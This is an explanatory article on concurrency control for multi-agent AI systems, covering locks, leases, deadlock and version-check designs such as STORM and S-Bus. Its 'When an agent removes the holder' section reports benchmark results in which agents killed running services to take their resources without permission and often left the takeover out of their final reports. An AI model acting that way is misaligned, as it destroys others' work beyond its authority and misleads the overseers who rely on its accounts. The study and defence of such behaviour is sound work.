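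Each step was reasonable by itself. The first Enactor had checked its plan, and the second was right to delete plans that should no longer have been in use. AWS had made each DNS update a transaction, so two Enactors could not leave a name half changed, but the check happened outside that transaction. The refund was lost in the same way: the reading was correct at first, but after a delay it was out of date, and the write still relied on it. A long delay was a rare malfunction for the Enactor, so the fault had no effect until one occurred, whereas an agent that stops to reason between reading and writing has such a delay every time.

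### Why few cases come to light

Few confirmed cases of AI agents overwriting or misleading one another are public. Meiklejohn's two migrations with the same number came from real work with coding agents, but on the developer's own project. The lost update in deer-flow is a real fault in a released application, but Khan demonstrated it with a test rather than a report of harm to users. Both are far smaller in scale than the DynamoDB outage and documented in far less detail.

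This is weak evidence that such incidents are rare. The DynamoDB race drew attention because it brought down a service within moments, but a race between agents often causes no error. A file system accepts an outdated version of a file just as it accepts a current one, and each agent sees its own write succeed, as both agents did in the canary deployment.

Multi-agent systems often fail silently. In the tests in *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating such systems, 75% of failures raised no explicit error. The systems finished normally and returned plausible answers that proved unusable on inspection. That figure covers failures of every kind and doesn't show how many were races, but it suggests that counting error messages would miss most failures.

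Rerunning the work also tends to hide a race, because the timing changes and the agents may not overlap in the same place. In Mikhalev's longest test without a pause, 4 of 2,000 attempts lost a file. At that rate, a developer who made 20 commits would have a 96% chance of losing nothing, and would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A developer whose agents fail once and then succeed has little reason to investigate. Language models give varying results even without concurrency, so the developer would naturally assume that the model made a mistake.

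Finding the true cause of a failure requires a single ordered record of what every agent read and wrote, because one agent's log will usually look correct on its own. The final answer is even less useful. *MAESTRO* gave several language models the same final responses along with the correct answers, and the models disagreed about what had gone wrong.

Most benchmarks hide races because they report only how many tasks a system completed. Yang and colleagues point out that a system with a 70% success rate could be losing 20% of its runs to stale reads, and the score wouldn't show it. They propose benchmarks that run agents at several levels of contention, meaning competition for the same data, and record the conflicts and the computation wasted on them. If success falls as contention rises while the tasks and the model stay the same, the model's ability to do the tasks can't explain the drop.

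## Locks, leases and deadlock

A lock keeps other agents away from an item between one agent's read and the write that depends on it. An agent must ask for the lock before it uses the item, and must wait if another agent holds a conflicting lock.

A lock can be shared or exclusive. A shared lock permits reading, and any number of agents can hold one on the same item. An exclusive lock permits writing. An agent can get an exclusive lock only when no other agent holds a lock of either kind on the item, and while it holds that lock, no other agent can lock the item.

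### Two-phase locking

Locks help only if agents hold them long enough. Suppose the two agents in the refund example lock the account only during each tool call. A locks the account, reads 100 and unlocks it. B does the same two seconds later. A locks it again and writes 150. B then locks it and writes 80, which erases the refund even though no two calls overlapped. Git's index lock did not protect Mikhalev's scripted writers, for the same reason.

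Two-phase locking prevents this with one extra rule: after a transaction has released any lock, it may not acquire another. Yang and colleagues credit the method to Eswaran and colleagues (1976). If an agent's whole task is one transaction, it works like this:

1. Before reading an item, the agent takes a shared lock on it. Before writing, it takes an exclusive lock.
2. If another agent holds a conflicting lock, the agent waits.
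3. The agent keeps collecting locks as its work requires and releases none of them.
4. Once it has every lock it will need, it may start releasing them.

In the version that Lyu and colleagues describe, the agent holds all its locks until it commits. This also prevents dirty reads.

With two-phase locking, agent A takes an exclusive lock at 0 seconds because it will change the balance, and holds the lock until it has written 150 at 9 seconds. B requests the lock at 2 seconds and has to wait. B then reads 150, takes the same twelve seconds as before, and writes 130 at 21 seconds. The final balance is correct, but B writes it seven seconds later than it wrote the incorrect one.

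The proof that this gives serializability uses each transaction's lock point, the moment when it acquires its last lock. An arrow from A to B in the dependency graph means that both used some item, at least one of them wrote to it, and A went first. Their locks on that item conflicted, so B could not get its lock until A had released its own. A released nothing before its lock point, and B needed this lock to reach its own lock point, so A's lock point came first. Every arrow therefore runs from an earlier lock point to a later one, which means the graph has no cycle and the transactions can be queued in the order of their lock points.

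The proof assumes that a lock covers everything a read depends on. In the canary deployment, agent A would have needed to lock the list of deployments as well as the deployments in it.

### What the waiting costs

An agent may hold its locks for minutes, and Lyu and colleagues expect it to hold many of them. If the agent begins by searching a whole repository, two-phase locking gives it a shared lock on every file, and no other agent can write to those files until it finishes.

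Yang and colleagues conclude that locking blocks other agents for unacceptably long. Khan measured a milder penalty: locking raised costs to at most 1.6 times the unprotected level on GPT-4o and 2.3 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan says people commonly assume a tenfold increase. In a separate timing test on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, any delay from locking was indistinguishable from the normal variation in the models' speed.

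Both views can be right, because how much locking slows agents down depends on how much of each task needs the same lock. Only one agent can hold an exclusive lock at a time, so a long hold delays other agents only if they need that lock. If every task needs it for half of its running time, any number of agents together can finish at most twice as much work as one agent. If every task needs it for a twentieth of its running time, the limit is twenty times as much.

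### Leases and fencing tokens

An agent that crashes while holding a lock never releases it, and other agents could wait forever. A lease avoids this by expiring after a set time unless its holder renews it. But the holder may still be running when its lease expires.

In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lease on a file, reads it, and then pauses for longer than the lease lasts. Another program gets the lease and changes the file. The first program resumes without detecting that its lease has expired, and overwrites the change. HBase, a distributed database, once had this fault. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't fix it, because the pause can come between the check and the write, as it did in the DynamoDB outage.

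Kleppmann argued that such pauses occur, citing examples such as programs that stop for minutes to reclaim memory and a GitHub incident in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. With agents, even an ordinary request would outlast a 30-second lease, since the median request in the developers' logs took 38 seconds.

Longer leases help, but a crashed agent then blocks the others for longer. Marcus' *Source code for src.core.assignment_lease*, part of a task manager for agents, uses leases that last hours and marks a lease as expiring soon when less than an hour remains. Alternatively, the software around the agent can keep renewing a short lease. Renewals show that the software is running, but the agent may be repeating the same steps without making progress.

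Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lock service issues with each lease and that is higher every time. The holder sends its token with each request, and the storage refuses any request whose token is lower than one it has already seen. Here is the refund example with a 30-second lease and a slower agent A:

| Time | Event | Highest token seen | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A gets token 33 and reads 100 | 33 | 100 |
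| 30 s | A's lease expires while A is reasoning | 33 | 100 |
| 31 s | B gets token 34 and reads 100 | 34 | 100 |
| 40 s | B writes 80 | 34 | 80 |
| 45 s | A tries to write 150, and the storage refuses | 34 | 80 |

A must now get a new lease and start again from 80, which leads to the correct balance of 130.

Kleppmann recommends tokens on every access under the lock, and the example shows why reads need them too. Suppose the storage checked tokens only on writes, and A's write arrived at 35 seconds. The storage would not yet have recorded token 34, so it would accept A's write of 150. B would then write 80 based on its old reading, and the refund would be lost. The time between B's read and write is tiny for an ordinary program, but it may be minutes for an agent.

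The lock service cannot enforce fencing tokens alone. Hazelcast offers a lock that issues them, but according to its documentation, the external service that receives the write must reject stale tokens. An ordinary file system has no way to accept a token with a write. The software that carries out an agent's tool calls could check tokens instead, but only if every write passes through it. An agent that can run arbitrary commands can easily write to a file without going through that software.

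How much this matters depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann distinguishes locks for efficiency, which keep two workers from doing the same job, from locks for correctness, which keep them from damaging data. If an efficiency lock occasionally fails, some work is done twice. Two large coding projects whose agents managed their own locks differed in roughly this way.

### Lock files in the C compiler project

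*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and pushed finished work to a shared Git repository.

The agents used lock files to avoid choosing the same task. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, writes out the procedure as Git commands, in simplified form:

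1. The agent creates a file named after the task, such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`, writes its own name in it and commits it.
2. It pulls the latest changes from the common repository and pushes its claim.
3. If another agent has already claimed the task, the two files conflict, and the later agent has to pick something else.
4. When the work is done, the agent merges the others' changes, deletes the file and pushes again.

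The file needs to include the agent's name because if two agents added files with the same name and identical contents, Git would merge them without a conflict, and both agents would treat the task as theirs. In the slides, agents on one machine claim a task by creating a directory with `mkdir` instead of adding a file. That command fails if the directory already exists, so it checks for a claim and makes one in a single step.

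These were efficiency locks. They covered task names but not the code, so agents with different tasks could still edit the same file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could handle them. A failed claim would have wasted about one session, which cost $10 on average.

The scheme stopped helping when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is a single large program to compile. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini's solution was a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. Different agents then saw different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again.

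Carlini does not mention any expiry for the claims. One agent accidentally ran a command that killed its own process and ended its loop. If it held a claim at that moment, the claim's file would have stayed in the repository until someone removed it.

### Cursor's coordination file

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a much worse experience with locks while building a web browser with agents. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents began as equals that shared one coordination file. Each checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

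Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to acquire it when they already had it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin gives the equivalent as one to three agents and adds that further prompting did not help. By the calculation above, twenty agents would work at the pace of two or three if each held the lock for a third to a half of its working time.

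The two designs differed in what an agent locked and in who enforced it:

| | C compiler | Cursor's first design |
|---|---|---|
| What the lock covered | One task | The list of everyone's tasks |
| Number of locks | One for each task | One for all agents |
| When an agent held it | For the whole task | While using the list, and often longer |
| Who enforced it | Git, when an agent pushed its claim | The agents themselves |
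| Result of misuse | Duplicate work | Everyone waits, or the list becomes unreliable |

The compiler's agents held their locks for longer than Cursor's, but this did little harm because the other agents had plenty of unclaimed tasks, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same lock. Git also kept claims unique without relying on the agents' discipline, although an agent could still have worked on a task without claiming it. The projects used different models and prompts too, so the comparison suggests reasons for the difference but doesn't prove them.

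Some coordination tools let the developer choose who enforces a lock. By default, task_graph_mcp uses marks that only warn an agent when another agent is using a file, but it also has exclusive locks that return an error.

Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency control, which let agents read freely but rejected a write if the state had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but Lin found that agents with equal roles avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then split the agents into planners, which divided up the work, and workers, which carried out their assigned tasks without coordinating with each other. In the final design, each worker had its own copy of the repository and reported back to the planner that requested the task. Hundreds of workers could then run at once, mainly because agents no longer had to negotiate over a shared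 list.

Some locks remained. Git uses coarse locks internally, which Lin calls unworkable for hundreds of agents in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Cursor wrote its own version control system, which raised the peak from about 1,000 commits an hour to about 1,000 a second. When a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks new commits to it while another agent splits the file. This is in effect an exclusive lock, but the system holds it, so workers cannot forget to release it.

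### When an agent removes the holder

A database client that cannot get a lock can do little but wait, but an agent with enough privileges can also delete the lock file or kill the process that holds the lock.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do such things. In each of 268 cases, a program was already doing useful work when the agent received a task that needed the same resource. Leases and locks were one of five kinds of conflict; others included full disks and occupied network ports. The agent could stop the existing program, but nobody had told it whether it was allowed to.

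In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the existing one failed. The 17 models included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, so recent models have this weakness too. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job and found a live service using the graphics processor. It killed the service and reported only that training was running. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers, the final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone made takeovers less common but did not end them.

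Every case contained a conflict by design, so the 44.5% figure measures how agents act once they meet a conflict, not how often they meet one. It also combines all five kinds of conflict. Even so, a lock that an agent can remove works only if the agent respects it.

*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the barrier in software outside the agent. The system records who holds each resource and checks every proposed action against that record. An agent can displace a healthy holder only with specific permission. Without it, the system may limit the action, suggest an alternative or make the agent wait. In 60 conflicts, agents instructed to protect existing tasks still made an unauthorised takeover in 73.3% of runs. With LeaseGuard there were none, and agents completed 91.7% of their tasks with the existing work intact.

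A plain lock that admitted one action at a time did no better than no protection, because an agent could still kill the holder when the agent's turn came. LeaseGuard also allowed a healthy program to be destroyed if it missed a renewal and its lease expired. A fencing token would not help, because the program would already be gone. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend reliable renewal, or a check on the holder's health before the lease lapses. The agents in these tests were two very small models choosing from a fixed list of actions, and LeaseGuard covers only actions that pass through it, so its perfect score may not carry over to agents with a command line.

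### Deadlock

Even with perfect enforcement, two agents can each wait for a lock that the other holds. This can happen with a single record. If both agents in the refund example take shared locks to read the balance, each will then ask for an exclusive lock to change it. Neither can get one while the other keeps its shared lock, so both wait forever. This is why agent A took an exclusive lock from the start.

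With the same timing, the canary deployment would also have deadlocked under two-phase locking. Agent A would have held a shared lock on the list of deployments, and agent B a shared lock on `geo`. B would then have needed an exclusive lock on the list to create the canary, and A would have needed one on `geo` to repair it. In *The Dangers of Replication and a Solution*, Gray, Helland and colleagues describe locking as turning potential anomalies into waits or deadlocks. Here, the cycle in the dependency graph would have become a deadlock, with each agent waiting for the other to release its shared lock.

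That is an improvement, because a lock manager can detect the cycle and stop one of the agents. B has changed nothing yet, so it can start again after A finishes and copy the correct image. But as Lyu and colleagues point out, stopping an agent does not undo changes it has already made to a live system.

A deadlock requires four conditions, which Edward Coffman and colleagues set out in 1971. Removing any one of them prevents it, but each method is harder to use with agents:

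- **Mutual exclusion:** only one agent at a time can use an item. Separate copies remove this condition, but somebody must later combine them.
- **Hold and wait:** an agent keeps the locks it has while it asks for more. It could request everything at the start, but an agent rarely knows by then what it will need.
- **No preemption:** nobody can take a lock away from its holder. Databases break this condition by stopping a transaction and rerunning it, which is cheap for a few milliseconds of work and expensive for several minutes of reasoning.
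- **Circular wait:** the agents wait for each other in a circle. If everyone acquires locks in the same order, such as alphabetically by filename, no circle can form. But an agent that has locked `parser` and then discovers that it needs `config` must release its locks and begin again.

### How deadlocks grow with longer work

Gray and colleagues estimated in 1996 how often transactions wait and deadlock. Suppose *n* transactions are running, each locks *k* records one after another, and the database has *D* records. On average the others are about halfway through, so together they hold about *nk*/2 locks. Each new request then has a chance of *nk*/2*D* of hitting one of them. Over *k* requests,

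chance that a transaction waits ≈ *nk*² / 2*D*.

For a deadlock between two transactions, one must wait for the other, and that particular one must also wait for it. This squares the chance of waiting and divides it by *n*:

chance that a transaction deadlocks ≈ *nk*⁴ / 4*D*².

This example has 10,000 records, and a new transaction starts every ten seconds. The table compares a database transaction with two agents that each take 100 seconds, one of which locks twice as many records as the other.

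| | Database transaction | Agent | Agent with more locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.1 s | 100 s | 100 s |
| Average number running | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Records locked by each | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of waiting | 0.005% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of deadlock | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 250 |

Work that takes 1,000 times as long is 1,000 times as likely to deadlock. Doubling the number of locks without lengthening the work multiplies the likelihood by another 16. When extra locks also take extra time, deadlocks increase even faster, and Gray and colleagues calculate that transactions ten times as large deadlock 100,000 times as often. Under locking, an agent may therefore cause more deadlocks by reading widely than by working slowly. Adding agents also increases deadlocks, since doubling the transactions per second quadruples the deadlocks per second.

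The formulas hold only while waits are rare. They also ignore read locks and assume that transactions access records evenly, whereas agents read a lot and often work on the same few files. Real rates should therefore be higher. In the deliberately contended tests by Lyu and colleagues, two-phase locking deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial.

### Language models as dining philosophers

The standard classroom example of deadlock, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra, has five philosophers at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left and hold it while waiting for the one on their right, they wait forever.

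A benchmark from February 2026 gave the seats to language models. At each step an agent could take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it held, or wait. The prompt explained the danger of deadlock and asked the agents to avoid it. With five agents choosing simultaneously and unable to talk, the results were as follows:

| Model | Runs | Deadlocked | 95% interval | Meals per step, whole table |
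|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.15 |

Agents that chose at random deadlocked least often, though GPT-5.2's interval overlaps theirs. This deadlock happens when agents make the same choice at the same moment, as copies of one model in identical positions tend to do. Random choices are less likely to match. However, the random agents did not get the most work done, since three of the models served more meals.

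When the agents acted one after another, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked, but Claude failed to make progress in 12 of 20 runs, mostly because it was too cautious. It chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, and in the failed runs no philosopher held two forks at any point.

One round of messages before each action did not measurably reduce deadlocks. Gemini's deadlock rate went from 90.0% to 86.7%, and Llama's from 76.7% to 93.3%, with 30 runs each and widely overlapping intervals. When all agents announce their plans at the same time, none has yet heard a plan to adjust to. With three rounds, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 runs but needed four to five times as many model calls. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

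A simple rule in the prompt worked equally well and needed no extra calls. Even-numbered philosophers were to take the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones the left. This breaks the circle of waiting, and Gemini again had no deadlocks in 20 runs. Throughput was 0.73 meals per step, the highest of any condition with five agents. Nobody tried the rule or the longer discussions on the other four models.

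One paragraph of prompting was enough here, although Cursor found that more prompting did not fix its agents' use of locks. The tasks were very different. A philosopher applies the rule to its immediate choice, while Cursor's agents had to remember a lock through a long stretch of other work. Software can keep track of locks for the agents and also impose an order on the locks.

All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well handle the forks better. But Xie and colleagues recorded takeovers with later models, which is a reason not to rely on that. Those agents had usually recognised the conflict, and a model that understands what a lock is for can still decide to break it.

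## Rejecting writes based on outdated reads

Optimistic concurrency control lets every agent proceed without waiting for locks, and checks before each write whether another agent has interfered. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) proposed this as an alternative to locking. Gribble and Fox, in a summary with the same title, list the paper's objections to locks: even read-only transactions must take them, no general-purpose locking scheme is free of deadlock, and locks may be necessary only in the worst case.

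An optimistic transaction has up to three phases:

1. In the read phase, the transaction reads whatever it needs without asking permission, and keeps its intended writes in a private copy.
2. In the validation phase, the system checks whether anything the transaction read has changed since.
3. In the write phase, the system puts the writes into effect. If validation failed, it discards them instead, and the transaction starts again.

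Validation and writing have to happen as one step, or the data could change between them, as it did in the DynamoDB outage. Systems often use a lock for this, but they hold it only for milliseconds. An agent does all its reasoning in the read phase, when it doesn't block others.

Kung and Robinson treat returning the result of a query like a write, so it also needs validation. For example, an agent that tells a customer "your order has not shipped yet" has changed nothing in the database, but the customer may act on an answer that is already out of date.

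### Version numbers

The simplest form of the check needs only a version number that rises with every change. Suppose both agents in the refund example read a balance of 100 at version 7. Agent A sends 150 with the number 7, and the server accepts it and moves to version 8. Agent B then sends 80, also with the number 7, and the server rejects the write because the version is now 8. B reads again, finds 150, and writes 130.

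According to *S-Bus*, the web has had this mechanism since 1999. A server labels a page or record with an ETag, and the client returns the label in an If-Match header when it sends a change. If the label no longer matches, the server rejects the change.

If-Match protects only the item that the client is writing. In Yang and colleagues' example of the renamed function, nobody else changed the new module, so a check on its version would have passed. The writes from the two agents that each shut down a different server would also pass. Checking the item being written prevents lost updates, but to catch these other failures, the system must check everything the agent has read.

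A full check would have kept the canary deployment from staying faulty. Agent B could still create the canary at 6.1 seconds, because `geo` had not changed since B read it. When agent A tried to make its repairs at 8.2 seconds, the system would reject them because the list of deployments had changed. A would then list the deployments again, find four faulty ones and repair them all. But this works only if the list has its own version. If the system tracked only the versions of individual deployments, it would treat everything A had read as current.

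### The cost of starting again

The earlier rough model, in which other agents change records at random moments, also gives the cost of retrying. If an agent reads *r* objects at the start of a task that lasts *T*, and each object changes at an average rate λ, all of them stay unchanged with probability

(e^(−λ*T*))^*r* = e^(−λ*rT*).

If each failed attempt starts from scratch, the average number of attempts is one divided by this probability, or e^(λ*rT). The table shows the result for 20 objects that each change once an hour.

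| Length of task | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average attempts | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 99.994% | 1.0001 | 10 milliseconds |
| 1 minute | 72% | 1.4 | 1.4 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 14% | 7.4 | 44 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 1.8% | 55 | 11 hours |

The check adds almost no overhead for an ordinary program, but for an agent, doubling the task from 6 to 12 minutes raises the total time about fifteenfold. Use of tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, rises in the same way. Lyu and colleagues object to methods that abort and retry because these methods discard the reasoning that makes agents expensive.

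The formula assumes that changes arrive at a steady rate, that each object changes independently of the others, and that every attempt takes the same time and reads the same number of objects. Real changes often come together. If one commit alters several of the 20 files, the attempt can fail at fewer points, so it is more likely to succeed. If changes come in bursts, an agent that has just failed is likely to fail again. The formula also assumes that the agent reads everything at the start. If it reads the objects at even intervals through the task, each has half as long on average to change before the write, and the six-minute task succeeds 37% of the time.

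The average total time grows exponentially with the length of the task, so splitting the task into shorter transactions saves time. If the agent split its six minutes of work into six one-minute parts, each of which rereads the 20 objects and commits separately, the average total would fall from 44 minutes to 8.4. But other agents could then see the work half finished, and no check for outdated reads would cover the task as a whole.

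Repairing rejected work is also much faster than starting again. If a rejected agent needs only one minute to read what changed and revise its draft, the average total is 7.2 minutes. But the agent has to find every part of its draft that depended on the old version, which a database avoids by rerunning the transaction.

### STORM

Cursor tried optimistic control only briefly. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to every file that a coding agent has read. In the paper's system, STORM, a manager agent divides the work among several "engineers", gives each its own files to change, and reviews and commits the results. The engineers all work in the same copy of the repository.

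Each file has a version number. When an engineer opens a file through STORM's editor, the system adds the file *g* and its version *v* to that engineer's snapshot *S*. It accepts a write only if

for every (*g*, *v*) in *S*, the current version of *g* is still *v*.

A write to `parser.py` therefore fails if another agent has changed `parser.py` or any other file the engineer has read. The rejection message contains the current text of `parser.py` and, if that file has changed, the line-by-line differences. For other outdated files, it lists only their names and how far their versions have moved, so the engineer has to open them to see what changed.

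After rejecting a write, STORM briefly reserves the target file for the engineer whose write was rejected, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. This lock does not cover the other files the engineer relied on, so the retry can still fail.

STORM also tells engineers to put a one-line comment above every block they change, giving their name and the block's purpose. The comment may alert the next reader that two agents are writing the same helper function in different ways, which version numbers cannot show.

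### STORM against separate working copies

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a single agent and with engineers in separate Git worktrees, whose changes the system merged at the end. The main test was Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 real Python repositories with the code removed but the tests left in place. Up to four engineers rewrote the code in each. The table gives the average pass rate per repository, followed by the share of all tests passed. The second figure depends mostly on a few large repositories.

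| Model | Single agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% / 20.7% | 63.8% / 24.6% | 82.5% / 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% / 34.0% | 57.4% / 16.7% | 70.5% / 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% / 26.8% | 44.0% / 18.5% | 63.2% / 32.3% |

STORM beat separate worktrees on both measures with all three models. It also beat them on PaperBench, where agents write the code for published research papers, though with Sonnet the scores were close, at 74.1 to 72.7.

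STORM compares less favourably with a single agent. With Qwen and DeepSeek, the single agent had the higher average on Commit0-Lite, although it had only 100 steps, while the manager had 50 and each engineer had 80 per task. With Sonnet, the single agent cost $66 for the whole benchmark, against $212 for worktrees and $292 for STORM. Splitting the work could also make the results much worse. On `chardet`, a library that detects text encodings, Sonnet passed 99.7% of the tests alone and 22.1% with STORM. STORM's advantage over one agent was mostly in large repositories.

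It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the version check, because STORM's engineers also had the comments. When the comments were removed and the version check was kept, Sonnet's average fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, and its share of all tests fell from 46.2% to 26.6%. Most of the lead over worktrees disappeared, shrinking from 18.7 points to 7.1 on the first measure and from 21.6 points to 2.0 on the second.

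The comparison that comes closest to testing the check alone is between STORM without comments and engineers who had only instructions to stay out of each other's files. Those engineers averaged 65.4% and passed 24.0% of all tests, which is 5.5 and 2.6 points lower than STORM without comments. With 16 repositories, gaps of this size could be due to chance.

A case study in the same paper has a similar problem. In the template library `jinja`, engineers in separate worktrees caused a merge conflict involving a shared file, and one had to redo its work. With STORM, the manager noticed the dependency in advance and assigned both files to one engineer. No write in that group of tasks was rejected, so planning prevented the conflict, not the version check.

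When the team limit rose from two engineers to eight, Sonnet's average score on Commit0-Lite rose from 71.3% to 87.1%. The cost rose from $199 to $429, while the running time stayed at about 13 hours. But the share of first-round tasks that overlapped another engineer's files also rose, from 21.7% with a limit of four engineers to 35.1% with a limit of eight.

STORM checks only writes made through its own editor, so an engineer can still change a file from the command line. The system can detect such a change afterwards but cannot prevent it, which is a serious gap because coding agents use the command line so often. STORM also tracks whole files, so two engineers who change unrelated functions in one file will still conflict. Files that everybody edits, such as a package's `__init__.py`, become bottlenecks. Checking individual functions or lines would cause fewer needless rejections, but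 the system would have to track lines that move with every edit.

### Working out what an agent has read

STORM knows what its engineers have read because they open files through its editor. *S-Bus* works out the same information from web traffic, without any change to the agents. They share named texts through a web server, and every request for a text includes the agent's identifier. Before the server replies, it adds the text's name and version to a log for that agent. When the agent sends a write, the server does the following:

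1. It assembles the agent's read set from the log.
2. It locks the store.
3. It compares the logged versions of all the other texts with their current versions, and refuses the write if any has changed.
4. It checks the version of the text that the agent wants to change.
5. It saves the change, raises the version number and releases the lock.

In the earlier example, where one agent switched the database schema to SQLite, the server would refuse the other two agents' writes until they had read the new schema.

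Without the check, 92% of writes in the data-pipeline trials relied on outdated readings. With it, none of the 638 accepted writes did. The check rejected writes about 15 times per trial, or roughly once for every accepted write, but all the trials still finished.

Rejections are more frequent when all the agents write to the same text. With four agents, the server refused 67.6% of attempts, and with sixteen it refused 86.9%. If attempts fail independently with probability *p*, an agent succeeds within *K* attempts with probability 1 − *p*^*K*. With sixteen agents, an agent would therefore succeed within S-Bus's default limit of five attempts only about half the time, and would need up to 22 attempts for a 95% chance of success. *S-Bus* recommends allowing at least twice the calculated number of attempts when conflicts come in bursts.

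Existing systems already offer this guarantee. In a test with 427,308 rejected writes, S-Bus, PostgreSQL at its serializable level and the data store Redis accepted no stale writes. S-Bus adds an automatic record of reads, which an ordinary database would have only if someone wrote software to supply it.

That record is incomplete, because a server that checked only the latest requests would miss most of what an agent was using. Across ten kinds of programming task, only 26.1% of the texts that agents referred to in a given step were ones they had fetched in that step, with a range of 16.4% to 48.9%. The rest were already in their context.

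S-Bus avoids much of this problem by keeping the log for the whole session. In a later experiment, the log contained 99.8% of the texts that agents reported using. But those reports are unreliable. In a separate sample, a language model classified 32% of the texts agents reported using as having had no influence on their work, and a human annotator classified 49% that way.

The data in *S-Bus* don't support its conclusion that the log covers less than 70% of what agents really use. If only 0.2% of the texts agents report using are missing from the log, then at most about 0.4% of the correctly reported texts can be missing, even if half of the reports are false. The false reports instead suggest that the server may reject writes because of texts that did not matter. Nobody measured how often agents used a text without reporting it.

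Even a complete log doesn't show whether the agent has reconsidered its draft. One experiment used a tool that fetched the latest version of a text whenever an agent mentioned it. This updated the log but not the agent's draft, and the final texts were as badly corrupted as with no check. A rejection is useful only if the agent then revises its work, but an agent that rereads a file and resubmits the same draft will pass the check.

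Revision may not help when several agents write one text together. In the trials with investment portfolios and patient records, version checks preserved more contributions but also more contradictions. In another S-Bus experiment, four agents worked on one shared text in about 1,000 runs. A language model judged 40.6% of the results corrupted when every agent kept reading the latest version, and 29.1% when one agent worked from an old copy. The suggested explanation is that agents reading the same current text all proposed the same next step, while the agent with the old copy worked on something else. Nobody compared the model's judgements with those of human readers. *S-Bus* recommends that agents take turns on such texts, and use version checks when each agent writes its own text and reads the others'.

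### Inputs that the database cannot check

An agent may also rely on information from outside the shared store. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads the stock level, a supplier's certificate, the company's spending policy and a manager's approval. The database can check whether the stock level has changed, but it has no record of the other three.

Version numbers may not be enough, even if the system records one for every input an agent reads. For example, the issuing authority can revoke a certificate without altering the file. The file still matches what the agent read, but the certificate the agent relied on is no longer valid. He and Yu therefore record an input's content separately from whether it still applies.

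Their system passes everything the agent sees through software that records it. Before the agent writes, the system checks all the inputs and keeps them from changing until the write is permanent. For a certificate or an approval, this requires either some cooperation from whoever can revoke it or proof that it will stay valid until then.

The system has a strict mode, which rejects a write if any input has changed, and a more permissive mode, which accepts it if the new values still justify the action. If stock falls from 40 units to 38 while the agent prepares an order, the order may still be right. The permissive mode could avoid many of the needless rejections that occur in STORM and S-Bus, but somebody has to write a rule for each kind of action defining which changes matter. It also gives a weaker guarantee, because the agent's original reasoning may no longer be sound even though its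 conclusion is acceptable.

The prototype blocked every fault that He and Yu introduced in a set of 28 test cases. Its checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per write, which is negligible compared with the minutes of reasoning an agent may have to repeat when a write is rejected.

He and Yu also point out that a rejected write can leave the agent with a false belief. If the agent notes "order placed" before the database confirms the write, and the system then rejects it, the agent may carry on as though the order existed. Their system lets the agent record the order only once it has a receipt.

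### Starting without locks and adding them later

Locks make other agents wait, while optimistic control makes an agent repeat its work. *ATCC* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two inside a database. It runs an agent's whole task as one transaction, which starts without locks and can take them later.

To find out when locks would be most useful, Zhou and colleagues observed an agent that books flights. Its transactions took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for ordinary ones. The agent first searched broadly, then narrowed its options, and finally made the booking. The last stage accounted for over 90% of the agent's writes but only 3% of the rows it accessed. Aborting a transaction at that stage meant repeating 8 to 15 or more database queries and wasted up to 100,300 tokens.

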